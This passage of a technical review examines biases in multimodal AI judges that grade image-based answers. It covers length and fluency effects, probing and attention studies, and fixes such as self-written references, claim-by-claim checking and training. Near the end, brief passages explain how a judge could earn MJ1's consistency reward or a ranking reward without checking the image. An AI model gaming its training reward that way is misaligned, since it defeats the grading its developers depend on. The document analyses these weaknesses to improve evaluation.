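Filler had almost no effect in the experiment on explanations by Cai and colleagues. One condition added text in the form of an explanation that could have gone with any question. To measure how readily the judges accepted answers, Cai and colleagues calculated the criterion

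*c* = ½[*z*(share of wrong answers rejected) + *z*(share of correct answers rejected)],

which falls as a judge becomes more lenient. A plain explanation that supported the specific answer lowered *c* by 0.39. The generic text raised it by 0.08, so judges became slightly stricter. Among the wrong answers that judges had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted 36–39% after a plausible explanation and only 10% after the generic text.

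These results may be compatible with the other two. Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues asked judges which answer was better or how good it was, and a judge may count extra text as quality. Cai and colleagues asked only whether the answer was correct. This difference suggests asking for correctness as a separate verdict, but no experiment here compared the two instructions using the same judges and filler, so a developer should test this approach before relying on it.

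### What is known about fluency and confidence

No published experiment seems to have varied only fluency, or only how confident the wording is, for a judge that grades answers about images. The nearest evidence concerns persuasive style. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, ranging from threats to dense information. Three language models then rated how much rhetoric each explanation contained beyond its description of the evidence. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with how much the explanations reduced rejection of wrong answers.

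In the version where the writer had seen the image, threats had the highest rhetoric rating and reduced rejection by 15.2 points. Dense information had the lowest rating and reduced it by 14.4. A plain explanation with no technique reduced it by 12.7. For these judges, a reason that fitted the answer mattered far more than forceful presentation. An explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges stricter.

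The experiment does not rule out an effect of confidence. An explanation can be confident without being rhetorical, and every version argued for the answer without expressing doubt. Cai and colleagues also checked the explanations' fluency as a measure of quality, but they did not deliberately vary it.

Confidence affects text-only judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models that graded answers to factual questions against a reference answer. GPT-4o edited the answers to add either a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", or an expression of certainty, such as "I am confident that", and people checked and refined the wording. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers in their original wording, 90.1% with confident wording and 47.8% with a hedge. Llama-3-70B's acceptance rates varied much less, at 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%.

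The hedges also raised the share of wrong answers that Llama-3-8B rejected from 46.8% to 87.2%. The model became stricter with hedged answers in general, so its accuracy rose on the wrong ones and fell sharply on the correct ones. Human graders judged the answers by whether they were correct.

These figures should not be applied to judges that see images, because they come from old models that were given a written reference answer. Doubt can also be appropriate when part of a picture is blurred or hidden, so a multimodal judge may have reason to treat a hedge differently. The park bench answer stated that the name was not visible, which the photograph supports, so it was not a hedge. A test of hedging should compare "the mug is blue" with "I'm not certain, but the mug is blue", and leave answers that decline the question for a separate test.

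### Editing one feature and holding the facts fixed

An auditor can fill these gaps with a fairly small experiment:

1. Collect questions that each have one correct and one wrong answer, and check both answers against the image.
2. Choose one feature and write a rule for changing it, preferably one that a program can apply.
3. Have people compare a sample of the edited answers with the originals and confirm that the facts are the same.
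4. Grade each pair twice with the image, once with the edit in the correct answer and once with it in the wrong answer. Run both answer orders each time.
5. Grade the unedited pairs twice as well, to find out how many verdicts change by chance.

Studies of text-only judges provide usable rules for varying length and fluency. To vary length, *BabelJudge* (2026) appends sentences that the answer already contains, which cannot add a fact. To vary fluency, *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) alters spelling and punctuation without adding, removing or reordering content words. In answers about images, the fluency rule needs an exception for numbers, names and text quoted from the picture. If the question asks what a sign says, a misspelled answer may be wrong.

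The check in step 3 matters most when a language model writes the edits. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared the originals with 250 answers edited for verbosity and 250 edited for sentiment. Three of them rated each pair on a five-point scale for whether the edited answer preserved the original's factual claims, among other qualities. For a fluency edit, the auditor also needs to confirm that fluency changed. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that could help, because it tells the rater to judge only fluency and ignore false claims, relevance and length.

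Suppose a judge picks the correct answer in 80% of pairs when the correct answer has the padding and in 60% when the wrong answer has it. Its length bias is the difference, 20 points, and it picks the padded answer 60% of the time. The bias is always twice that share minus one, here 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so calculating it doesn't require correctness labels. The label errors that give a perfect judge a bias of 21 points in the split-sample method therefore have no effect here. Labels are still needed to measure how much the bias lowers accuracy.

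Detail needs a different design because adding a detail always adds a fact. The auditor can write four versions of one answer and have the judge score each of them:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | The mug is blue. |
| Filler | The mug is blue, which is its color. |
| True detail | The mug is blue, with a white rim. |
| False detail | The mug is blue, with a black rim. |

The last three versions have the same number of words. The filler score minus the plain score measures the effect of length, and the true-detail score minus the filler score measures the effect of detail at equal length. The difference between the true-detail and false-detail scores shows whether the judge checked the rim against the image. If the plain, filler, true-detail and false-detail versions score 6, 6, 8 and 8, the judge ignores length and adds two points for any detail, true or false. If they score 6,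 6, 8 and 3, it rewards detail only when the image supports it, and there is no reason to correct that preference.

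## Telling a judge that cannot see from one that ignores what it sees

A judge that prefers the answer "red" for a photograph of a blue mug may have misread the color, or it may have read the color correctly and graded the answer on its text anyway. Misreading calls for a sharper picture, a crop of the relevant part or a better vision model, while ignoring the image calls for a different judging procedure, and better vision may change little. In the park bench case, the judge answered the question correctly when it had no candidate answers to grade, so misreading the image was probably not the problem. Zou and colleagues give several more examples of this kind, but examples can't show how common the fault is.

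### Changing one visual fact

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often each fault occurs. Their method has five steps:

1. Take an answer that agrees with the known correct answer.
2. Have a strong VLM list up to six visual facts that matter to the question but do not appear in it, such as a color, a count or a position.
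3. Have a model rewrite the answer so that one or a few of these facts contradict the image. The rewrite keeps the original's format, reasoning and level of detail. Discard it if its final answer is still correct.
4. Have the judge grade both versions with the image. It makes an error if it scores the altered version as high as the original or higher.
5. Ask the judge the visual question directly, without showing it either answer.

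An error counts as a failure to see if the judge also gets the direct question wrong, and otherwise as a failure to use what it saw. Park and colleagues applied this test to two 7-billion-parameter judges, using material from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. The table gives the results as shares of all pairs.

| Judge | Errors with a wrong direct answer | Errors with a right direct answer | All errors |
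|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

By this count, Qwen could answer the visual question in 54% of the pairs it got wrong, and Flex-Judge in 60%. Flex-Judge learned to grade from text examples alone, yet it made fewer errors of both kinds. The first column includes only pairs that the judge got wrong, so it can fall without any improvement in vision. A judge that spots altered answers by other cues will have fewer errors in both columns.

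A second experiment compared rewrites in which the model changed only the visual facts with rewrites in which it also added mistakes to the reasoning. The untrained judges picked the original over the version with both kinds of error more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy dropped by more than 10% when only the visual facts were wrong. Park and colleagues conclude that these judges reliably reject a bad answer only when its reasoning is bad too.

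That conclusion is plausible, since a judge can spot broken reasoning without looking at the picture. But answers with both broken reasoning and wrong visual facts contain more mistakes, and any grader finds two mistakes more easily than one. An auditor repeating the experiment should add a version with broken reasoning and correct visual facts, and grade all the pairs once without the image.

### How far to trust the direct question

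A judge that can't make out the image may still guess the direct answer, and the test then records a failure of sight as a failure to use what it saw. If such a judge guesses correctly with probability *g*, and *a* is the measured share of errors with a wrong direct answer, the true share of sight failures is

*a* / (1 − *g*).

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *a* is 14.0%. If the direct questions had four equally likely options, correcting for guessing would raise sight failures to 18.7% of pairs and leave 11.8% for failures of use. With yes/no questions, sight failures would rise to 28.0%, leaving only 2.5%. Open questions are harder to guess at random, but the judge can still answer them from a language prior. The auditor should therefore also ask the direct question without the image and set aside the pairs for which the judge still answers correctly.

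The split also leaves out the pairs that the judge graded correctly. Suppose a judge errs on 300 of 1,000 pairs and answers the direct question correctly on 160 of those 300 (53%). If it also answers 53% of the direct questions correctly on the other 700 pairs, its error rate is 30% whether or not it can answer the question, so its ability to see the fact doesn't affect its verdicts. If it answers 95% correctly on the other pairs, its error rate is 19% when it can answer and 80% when it can't, and better vision would probably help a lot. The 300 errors look the same in both cases, so an audit should report all four combinations of right and wrong verdicts with right and wrong direct answers.

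The question should also avoid suggesting an answer, so "What color is the mug?" is better than "Is the mug blue?" It should ask about the altered fact itself. If the benchmark asks for the sum of two bars in a chart and the rewrite changes the height of one, a wrong sum may come from poor arithmetic rather than from misreading the chart. Asking about the same fact in several wordings reduces the effect of any one phrase and makes lucky guesses rarer.

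Even a well-worded question makes the task easier, because it names the detail to look for. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that VLMs often succeed when someone identifies the relevant evidence for them. A judge comparing two paragraphs has to find the deciding detail, such as the color of a mug, without that help. A correct answer to a direct question therefore shows that the judge can find the detail when asked, but not that it did so while grading.

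### Planting an error instead of editing the image

A judge whose verdict stays the same after an image is edited may be ignoring the image or may have missed that particular edit. To tell these apart, Khanbayov and Kurban also run a detection test on the original image, with planted errors like those in their map questions. If the wording doesn't reveal which version is correct, a judge that ignores the image will score the correct version higher at most half of the time, so a detection rate clearly above 50% shows that the judge uses the image at least sometimes.

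Together, the two tests estimate how many edits the judge missed. They measure the detection rate, *D*, and the share of verdicts that change after the edit, *F*. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's assumptions, *D* is the share of original images in which the judge reads the deciding fact correctly, and *F* is the same share for the edited images, so *D* − *F* is the drop in reading accuracy that the edit causes. Across nine judges and the two larger datasets, the median of *D* − *F* was 0.31. The median of *F*/*D* was 0.54, so the typical judge acted on about half of the edits to facts it could otherwise read.

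An auditor who used only the edited images would have wrongly dismissed some judges. In 6 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge scored low on the edit test but had a detection rate above 50%. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on the 22 remaining map questions, where it detected every planted error but never changed a verdict after an edit. This gap is less striking than it looks because the detection test compares scores, while the edit test counts only verdicts, and Khanbayov and Kurban found that the cutoff between verdicts hid some changes in score on this dataset. The newest judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did best on both tests, with an average detection rate of 0.87.

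The detection test does not replace the direct question. Khanbayov and Kurban use "the judge's reading" to mean the value its verdict relies on. If the judge registers that a mug is blue but bases its verdict on text describing it as red, its reading is red, just as if it had misperceived the color.

### When text contradicts the image

Researchers have tried the direct question, the planted errors and the image edits on judges. Most research on why models favor text over images tests models that answer questions, so its findings are only possible explanations for how judges behave.

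In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten VLMs an image, a question and text that could contradict the image. The 5,500 questions covered photographs, documents, mathematics and website brands. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that led to the right answer and another that led to a wrong one. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

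They first recorded each model's answer from the image alone and from the text alone, and kept the questions on which these differed. With *p*ₜₓₜ as the share of combined answers that matched the text-only answer and *p*ᵢₘ𝓰 as the share that matched the image-only answer, the Text Preference Ratio is

TPR = *p*ₜₓₜ / (*p*ₜₓₜ + *p*ᵢₘ𝓰).

The table gives results with misleading text on VQAv2, the balanced version of the VQA dataset.

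| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with misleading text | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

These models are about two years old, and they already differed widely. The best model on photographs did worse on mathematics, where Claude Sonnet's TPR was 29% and GPT-4o's was 49%. A low ratio doesn't guarantee that a model resists misleading text. Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o had almost the same TPR, but Qwen lost 35 points of accuracy and GPT-4o lost 8. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so a model can look robust when the contradiction merely confuses it.

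Instructions had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference from 16.8% to 14.2%. Placing the text before the image increased text preference in Phi-3.5, the only model on which Deng and colleagues tested the order. A developer can easily try both orders with a judge.

Models followed the text most often when they were confident in the answer from the text and unsure of the answer from the image. This makes the two faults harder to separate. A judge that is only weakly confident that a mug is blue may answer "blue" when nothing contradicts it, then accept a fluent answer that says "red". Under the direct-question test, this counts as a failure to use what the judge saw, but a sharper image might fix it.

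Deng and colleagues supplied the text in their experiments as background information, whereas a judge is told to evaluate the text it receives. That instruction should make a judge less likely to accept incorrect text, but Park and colleagues' results show that judges sometimes still accept it.

### Facts that the model encodes but does not report

Researchers can look inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a fact from the model's internal states. If a probe can recover the mug's color when the model answers incorrectly, the model encoded the color but lost it before answering.

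*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) probed a VLM's vision encoder, the part that processes the image, using pictures of animals with altered numbers of legs. The probe recovered the leg count about 95% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 50% of the time. The paper attributes this gap to memorized knowledge about animals. That can be only part of the explanation, because on abstract images, which showed no familiar animal, the probe scored 99% and the model 66%. The model was also very small, with a language component of half a billion parameters.

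*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked the familiar count and the count shown in the picture through the layers of Qwen models. Among cases where the model answered with the familiar count, a probe had favored the correct count at an intermediate layer in 49.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) also found the visual information inside models whose answers followed their priors. Larger models did better in its tests. At the final layer of InternVL2, the color in the image beat the expected color in 58% of cases with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 26 billion.

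A model can also lose visual information when it has no misleading fact to remember. In the Watanabe illusion, a person extends a partly hidden line by eye and misjudges where it ends. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) found the same error in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, even though probes on the model's vision encoder located the endpoint six to eight times more accurately than its answers did. Naming the illusion in the prompt or forcing the model to reason step by step about the picture made no clear difference.

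Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how much of a model's error comes from failing to detect visual evidence and how much from failing to use it. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. In 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, a probe found that the model's internal states for the object's part of the image favored the correct word, such as "red", over the alternatives.

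A probe can also find evidence that isn't there, so they calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found nothing. If *m* is the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing in the original image and *m*′ is the share after adding noise, the true share of errors with unused evidence is at least

1 − *m*/*m*′.

The bound was 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. It assumes that the probe fails at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise obscures it.

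This changes how an auditor should read Park and colleagues' results. Every error that Veikherman and colleagues studied was a wrong answer to a direct question, which Park and colleagues would count as a failure of sight. If the 70% figure applied to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 14.0 points of sight failures, the model would lack the visual evidence in only about 4 of those points. This is a rough illustration because the questions were different. Still, a wrong direct answer doesn't prove that the vision encoder is at fault, and replacing the encoder may not help.

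Part of this evidence should carry over to judges. In models of this design, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so when the image comes first, the model represents it the same way whether it then answers a question or grades two answers. Any difference between the two tasks must come from how the model uses that representation.

Probes can still overstate the information available to a model. Veikherman and colleagues used boxes that people had drawn around the objects, so their probe had the objects' locations and the model did not. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* found that its probes were better at identifying the parts of a correct solution than at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. It therefore does not treat the probes' success as proof that the model had solved the task internally.

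### Measuring attention to text and images

Another explanation is that models pay too little attention to images. In these models, attention is a set of weights that control how much each input token contributes as the model writes. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compared the weights on text and on other kinds of input. Let *A*ₜ be the total attention on text tokens, *A*ₒ the total on image tokens, and *N*ₜ and *N*ₒ the number of tokens of each kind. Their Modality Dominance Index is

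MDI = (*A*ₜ/*N*ₜ) / (*A*ₒ/*N*ₒ).

A value of 1 means that the average text token and the average image token receive equal attention. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the index was 33.1, which strongly favors text per token, but the image tokens together received 54.4% of the attention. Both are possible because the image took up roughly 40 times as many tokens as the text, according to these numbers.

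He, Liao and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Curse*, a 2026 conference paper, object that an index of this kind rises with image resolution. Rearranging the formula shows why:

MDI = (*A*ₜ/*A*ₒ) × (*N*ₒ/*N*ₜ).

Doubling an image's width and height gives about four times as many image tokens. If the total attention on the image and on the text stays the same, the index quadruples. He and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on images from 112 to 896 pixels on each side, which increases the token count about 64-fold. An index of 2 could therefore become 128 even if the model relied on the image as much as before. They propose comparing only inputs with similar numbers of tokens. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) reports a similar problem with a related measure and notes that many image tokens show only background, which lowers their average.

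Wu and colleagues' own experiments support the objection. When they gave an audio model ten copies of the same audio tokens, the index rose from 1.16 to 8.70. If the split of total attention had stayed the same, the index would have risen tenfold, so the text's share probably fell slightly even though the higher index indicated more text dominance. When they removed the least informative 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, the index fell from 15.63 to 3.46, but accuracy changed little, from 33.2% to 33.7%.

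Wu and colleagues also sorted questions by the index and removed the images. Accuracy dropped from 30% to 10% in the fifth of questions with the highest text dominance and rose from 15% to 20% in the lowest fifth. They conclude that the model makes little use of images where they matter most. The result is at least as good a reason to doubt the index, since a model that made little use of those images would not have lost two thirds of its correct answers without them. They acknowledge that the index describes where attention goes, not what causes the output.

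*Look on Demand* (2026) counters this by adding up the attention scores instead of averaging them, and image tokens still had a lower total than text tokens. But it used the raw scores from before the model converts them into weights. Adding the same constant to every raw score leaves the weights unchanged but changes the image's total more than the text's, because the image has more tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't settle how much attention the image receives.

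Changing the attention and watching the output is a better test. *EgoArgus* (2026) raised the attention of Qwen3.5-2B to all image tokens by a fixed amount and found the results brittle, with lower accuracy on questions whose answers were in the text. Veikherman and colleagues raised attention only to the part of the image containing the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had found the evidence and 12% of the other errors. However, somebody has to mark the object first, and a judge's input doesn't normally include such marks.

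## Making the judge check answers against the image

Most developers can't adjust the attention inside a judge, but they can change what it does before it gives a verdict. The easiest change is a new prompt. It takes more work to have the judge write a reference answer, check each claim separately or use outside vision tools. Retraining the judge takes the most work. Most of these corrections raise accuracy, but few researchers have checked whether the corrected judge relies more on the image.

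### Telling the judge to inspect every input

Lee and colleagues tried two changes to the scoring prompt they had used with black and unrelated images. The first is an instruction to verify the question, the image and the answer. The second is a procedure in which the judge breaks the grading criteria into parts, inspects each input in turn and combines its findings into a score. Neither change needs training or a second call, though the procedure makes the judge write more. The table gives the scores averaged over all nine tests.

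| Judge | Original prompt | Told to verify every input | Made to inspect each in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

A prompt that only explained what each score from 1 to 10 means changed these figures by at most 0.016, so a longer prompt is not enough by itself.

The inspection procedure had two large effects on LLaVA-Critic's scoring, though its overall score barely changed. Its Bias-Deviation, the fall in score as a share of the largest possible fall, rose from 0.238 to 0.453 with a black image and from 0.452 to 0.572 with an unrelated one. Its scores also became less steady, and its average on the four tests with harmless changes fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Some of the larger falls with a black image therefore come from this unsteadiness. If half of the swings in score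 are downward, they account for roughly 0.13 of the new black-image result and 0.06 of the old one, which still leaves a real increase.

GPT-5 mini lost less stability. The procedure raised its Bias-Deviation from 0.111 to 0.372 with a black image and from 0.183 to 0.399 with an unrelated one, while its average on the four harmless changes fell only from 0.916 to 0.889. However, it penalized answers to the wrong question less, with Bias-Deviation on that test falling from 0.995 to 0.852. Even with the procedure, an answer that scored 8 with its own image would lose only 2.8 points with an unrelated one, compared with 1.3 before, and would still score above 5.

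These tests show that the judges reacted more strongly to a missing or wrong image. Because the tests don't use labels for correct and incorrect answers, they don't measure whether the grades became more accurate when the image was right.

### Giving the judge a reference it wrote itself

A judge that can answer a question correctly but grades it wrongly might do better with its own answer in front of it. The visual fact would then be in text, as the candidate answers are. Zou and colleagues tested three versions of this idea. In each, the judge model first writes something about the image and then grades with that text as well as the image:

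- **Caption.** The model describes the image in general terms.
- **Own answer.** The model answers the question without seeing the candidates.
- **BIRCH.** The model corrects both candidates against the image and merges the corrected versions into one reference.

BIRCH does the correcting and merging in one call. It prompts the model to fix anything that conflicts with the image, remove claims the image can't support, and note what it removed and why. In one example, the model changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact aircraft model can't be confirmed. In a second call, the judge compares the two original answers with the merged reference and picks the better answer.

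The park bench pair shows how the three methods differ. The caption described the scene without mentioning whether a name was visible, so the judge had nothing to check the invented name against and still picked the false answer. When the model answered the question itself, it wrote that no sign indicated the park's name, and with this answer as a reference the judge picked correctly. Zou and colleagues illustrate BIRCH with other pairs, but its steps can be applied here too. The model should leave the true answer unchanged and remove the name and the inscription from the false one. The merged reference would then state that no name is visible and keep any accurate details about the bench from either answer.

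The reason to correct the candidates instead of writing a fresh answer is to keep those accurate details. Another question was about the make of a car. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that it was a Volkswagen. People had preferred a candidate that also said the car was electric or hybrid, since it was plugged into a charging cable. With its own short answer as the reference, Gemini rejected this candidate for speculating. With BIRCH's reference, which included the cable, Gemini chose the candidate people had preferred.

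The table gives accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge for five of the eight judges tested.

| Judge | No reference | Caption | Own answer | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.79 | 65.14 | 75.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.63 | 68.04 | 69.21 | 73.37 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.28 | 66.73 | 63.18 | 75.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21 | 54.69 | 53.28 | 59.48 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.19 | 59.07 | 59.11 | 63.11 |

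Across all eight judges and both benchmarks, the caption raised accuracy in 8 of 16 cases and lowered it in the other 8. The judge's own answer raised it in 9 and lowered it in 7. Neither method changed accuracy by more than 3 points in any case. BIRCH raised accuracy in all 16 cases, by 2.6 to 9.8 points.

Using its own answer as a reference didn't help GPT-4o overall. The reference raised accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs, which are about twice as common. BIRCH raised accuracy on both groups, to 45.3% and 90.1%, and about two thirds of its overall gain came from the smaller group.

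### What BIRCH leaves uncorrected

BIRCH reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias from 59.0 to 44.8 points, so most of it remained. When the less detailed answer was the better one, GPT-4o still chose it less than half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 chose it 52.0% and 50.7% of the time, only slightly above chance.

Zou and colleagues describe two ways BIRCH fails. Sometimes the reference is wrong. In the case where the correct figure was 5,200 million, GPT-4o copied 5.2 million from the more detailed answer into the reference, then preferred that answer because it matched. In other cases the reference is right but the judge still picks the more detailed answer, as it did with the answer that never said what the balloon was filled with.

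The prompts may contribute to both failures. When the two answers make the same point, the merging prompt requires the model to keep the version that is more accurate, but also more comprehensive, creative and detailed. The grading prompt describes the merged text as a "reliable and accurate reference answer", although nobody has checked it. A developer using this method could remove the preference for detail from the merging prompt and tell the judge that the image overrides the reference.

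A reference written after reading the candidates can also copy their mistakes, unlike one written beforehand. One of the published successes may be an example. The question was which country a map highlighted. Llama 3.2 first answered New Zealand, and while grading it described New Zealand as dark green. One candidate named both Australia and New Zealand, and BIRCH's merged reference listed both as highlighted. The judge then chose that candidate, as the human annotators had. But the question asks for one country, and the description of New Zealand as dark green suggests that Llama's first answer may have been right. If so, the candidate's error entered the reference, and both the judge and the annotators accepted it.

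A judge with weak vision has less to gain, because it has to find the errors itself. When GPT-5 scored references and candidates for correctness, Gemini 2.5 Flash's references averaged 4.38 and those of the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74. The two sets of candidates averaged 3.10 and 3.21. LLaVA's accuracy as a judge rose by only about 3 points.

BIRCH roughly doubles the running time. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one A100 GPU, the average rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds per pair. The other two methods also need an extra call but gained almost nothing, so the extra call alone doesn't explain BIRCH's results.

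### Checking one claim at a time

*MJ1*, published in March 2026, puts the checking inside a single response. The judge writes five parts in a fixed order:

1. It describes each image.
2. It lists the claims in each answer that can be checked.
3. It compares each claim with its description.
4. It evaluates both answers on the criteria for the task.
5. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

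For the answer "blue, with a thin white rim", the judge would list the mug's color and its rim as separate claims. A correct color is then less likely to make the judge overlook a false rim than if it formed a single overall impression. The judge would describe the image first because, according to *MJ1*, a model's attention to the image weakens as its output gets longer.

The prompt alone had a small effect. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model not trained for this procedure, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging image edits and from 53.4% to 55.1% on judging answers to visual reasoning questions. Each test used 500 pairs. If the new prompt changed whether the judge was correct on 20% of them, the standard error of each gain is about 2 points. The gain on image edits would then be borderline significant, and the gain on reasoning questions, which are closer to ordinary answer grading,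 could easily be chance.

The gains after training were much larger. The researchers first trained the model to imitate written examples of the procedure, then used reinforcement learning. The training data contained 70,000 examples, 20,000 of them from visual reasoning. Average accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose from 58.5% to 77.0%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. On the reasoning task, it rose from 57.3% to 76.4%, below Gemini 3 Pro's 79.5%. *MJ1* does not compare this judge with one trained on the same examples but left to reason in its own way, so most of the 18.5-point gain may come from the training data rather than the five steps.

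The reinforcement learning reward had three parts: up to 0.2 for the correct format, 1 for choosing the right answer, and 1 for consistency. To measure consistency, a program swaps the two answers in the input and in the written checks, then has the judge redo its evaluation and scores. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same answer after the swap. Before this reward was added, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it chose each nearly equally often.

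*MJ1* also presents the consistency reward as an incentive to use the image, but that argument is weak. A judge that always picks the longer answer passes the swap test every time, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer. Only the reward for correctness penalizes this habit, and only on examples where the longer answer is worse. The paper acknowledges that a judge might earn the reward with text that is coherent but unrelated to the image.

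The researchers replaced the images only for the untrained model. With blank or shuffled images, its accuracy fell close to chance. The model therefore needed the images under the new prompt, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with the open-ended prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the new prompt made the model use them more. Half of the tasks in this set also involved judging edited images, where the images are themselves the answers.

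### Adding vision tools

A judge that misreads the image will also misread it while writing a reference or a list of observations. Outside tools can supply evidence the judge would miss. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with judges that grade spoken-style assistance for blind and low-vision people. The judge receives a video, a question and a response, and has to identify what is wrong with the response from a list of 12 faults, such as leaving out something visible, contradicting itself or calling an unsafe path safe.

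Their VIA-Judge-Agent works in four stages. It first checks the text for faults in how the response addresses the user, such as redundancy. It then runs separate programs that detect objects, estimate depth, locate things in three dimensions and track them over time. Next, the judge uses this evidence to check the response for errors of perception, reasoning and advice. Finally, the system returns the two faults it is most confident about.

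When each response had one planted fault, the system raised average accuracy across three sets of videos from 24.8% to 29.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 52.5% to 56.4% for GPT-5.4. Qwen3-VL remained a poor judge even with the tools, given that the judge gets two guesses and random guessing among 12 equally common faults would score about 17%.

An ablation on 1,000 responses from each set shows that the tools and the fixed order of checks both matter. With Qwen3-VL, the complete system scored 29.8%, compared with 25.9% without the tools and 21.1% with the tools but without the fixed order. The last score is below the judge's usual unaided score, though that was measured on a different sample. Without instructions for using it, a list of detected objects and distances may just be more text to confuse the judge.

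The tools increase grading time from about 13.5 seconds per response to between 64 and 124 seconds, depending on the length of the video. A developer who needs grades for millions of training examples probably can't use them on every response, but could reserve them for those on which faster judges disagree.

Zhao and colleagues also had a model revise responses using the judge's feedback. In a pilot study, two blind or low-vision people each compared 20 pairs of revisions. They preferred the revision based on VIA-Judge-Agent's feedback in 67.5% of comparisons and the one based on the plain judge's feedback in 17.5%. They rated how clear and useful the responses seemed and did not verify what the videos showed, so they could also have preferred a response with richer but false detail.

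Cropping is a simpler use of the same principle. The judge identifies the part of the image that a claim depends on, and a program enlarges that part and returns it as a second image. This could help when the deciding detail is a small chart label or a partly hidden dog, but it is unlikely to help if the judge can already read the label and still scores the longer answer higher.

### Training the judge to rank visual errors

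Park and colleagues, whose test separates errors of sight from failures to use what the judge saw, also trained judges to make fewer of both. Their training set, published in June 2026, contains about 3,000 examples with three answers each:

1. a correct answer;
2. a version with a visual error, such as a wrong color or count;
3. a version with a visual error and faulty reasoning.

The judge has to put them in this order. A perfect ranking earns a reward of 1, and a completely reversed one earns 0. Swapping two neighboring answers in the correct ranking earns 2/3, and the two remaining orders earn 1/3. Output in the wrong format also earns 0. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples five attempts at each example and makes those with above-average rewards more likely in future.

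A judge can earn much of this reward without looking at the image. Suppose it recognizes the answer with faulty reasoning from the text, always ranks that answer last, and orders the other two at random. Half of its rankings earn 1 and half earn 2/3, for an average of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random rankings. The method still gives the judge an incentive to check the image, because attempts that put the correct answer first earn more than the other attempts at the same example.

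Training reduced Flex-Judge-VL-7B's error rate on pairs that differ only in visual facts from 23.5% to 14.3%. Cases where the judge erred despite answering the direct visual question correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of pairs, and cases where it also got that question wrong fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. The larger improvement was in using visual information, as intended.

However, Park and colleagues built the test pairs in much the same way as the training examples. In both sets, a language model rewrote correct answers to introduce errors, so the trained judge may have learned to recognize signs of rewriting. An auditor can check this by having the judge rank the answers without the image. It should do no better than chance at telling the correct answer from the version with only a visual error.

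Agreement with human graders improved much less on MLLM-as-a-Judge, which the researchers kept out of the training data. Accuracy on pairs without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge, from 66.3% to 69.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, and from 69.4% to 70.9% for a larger, 32-billion-parameter Flex-Judge.

Park and colleagues also report that their judges match GPT-4o at scoring single answers, with average correlations of 0.466 and 0.457 against GPT-4o's 0.439. These averages don't seem comparable. GPT-4o's figure is the plain average of its correlations on 14 datasets, but the same calculation gives only 0.350 for the trained Flex-Judge and 0.381 for the trained Qwen model. By this calculation, both models improved with training, from 0.303 and 0.356, but neither matched GPT-4o.

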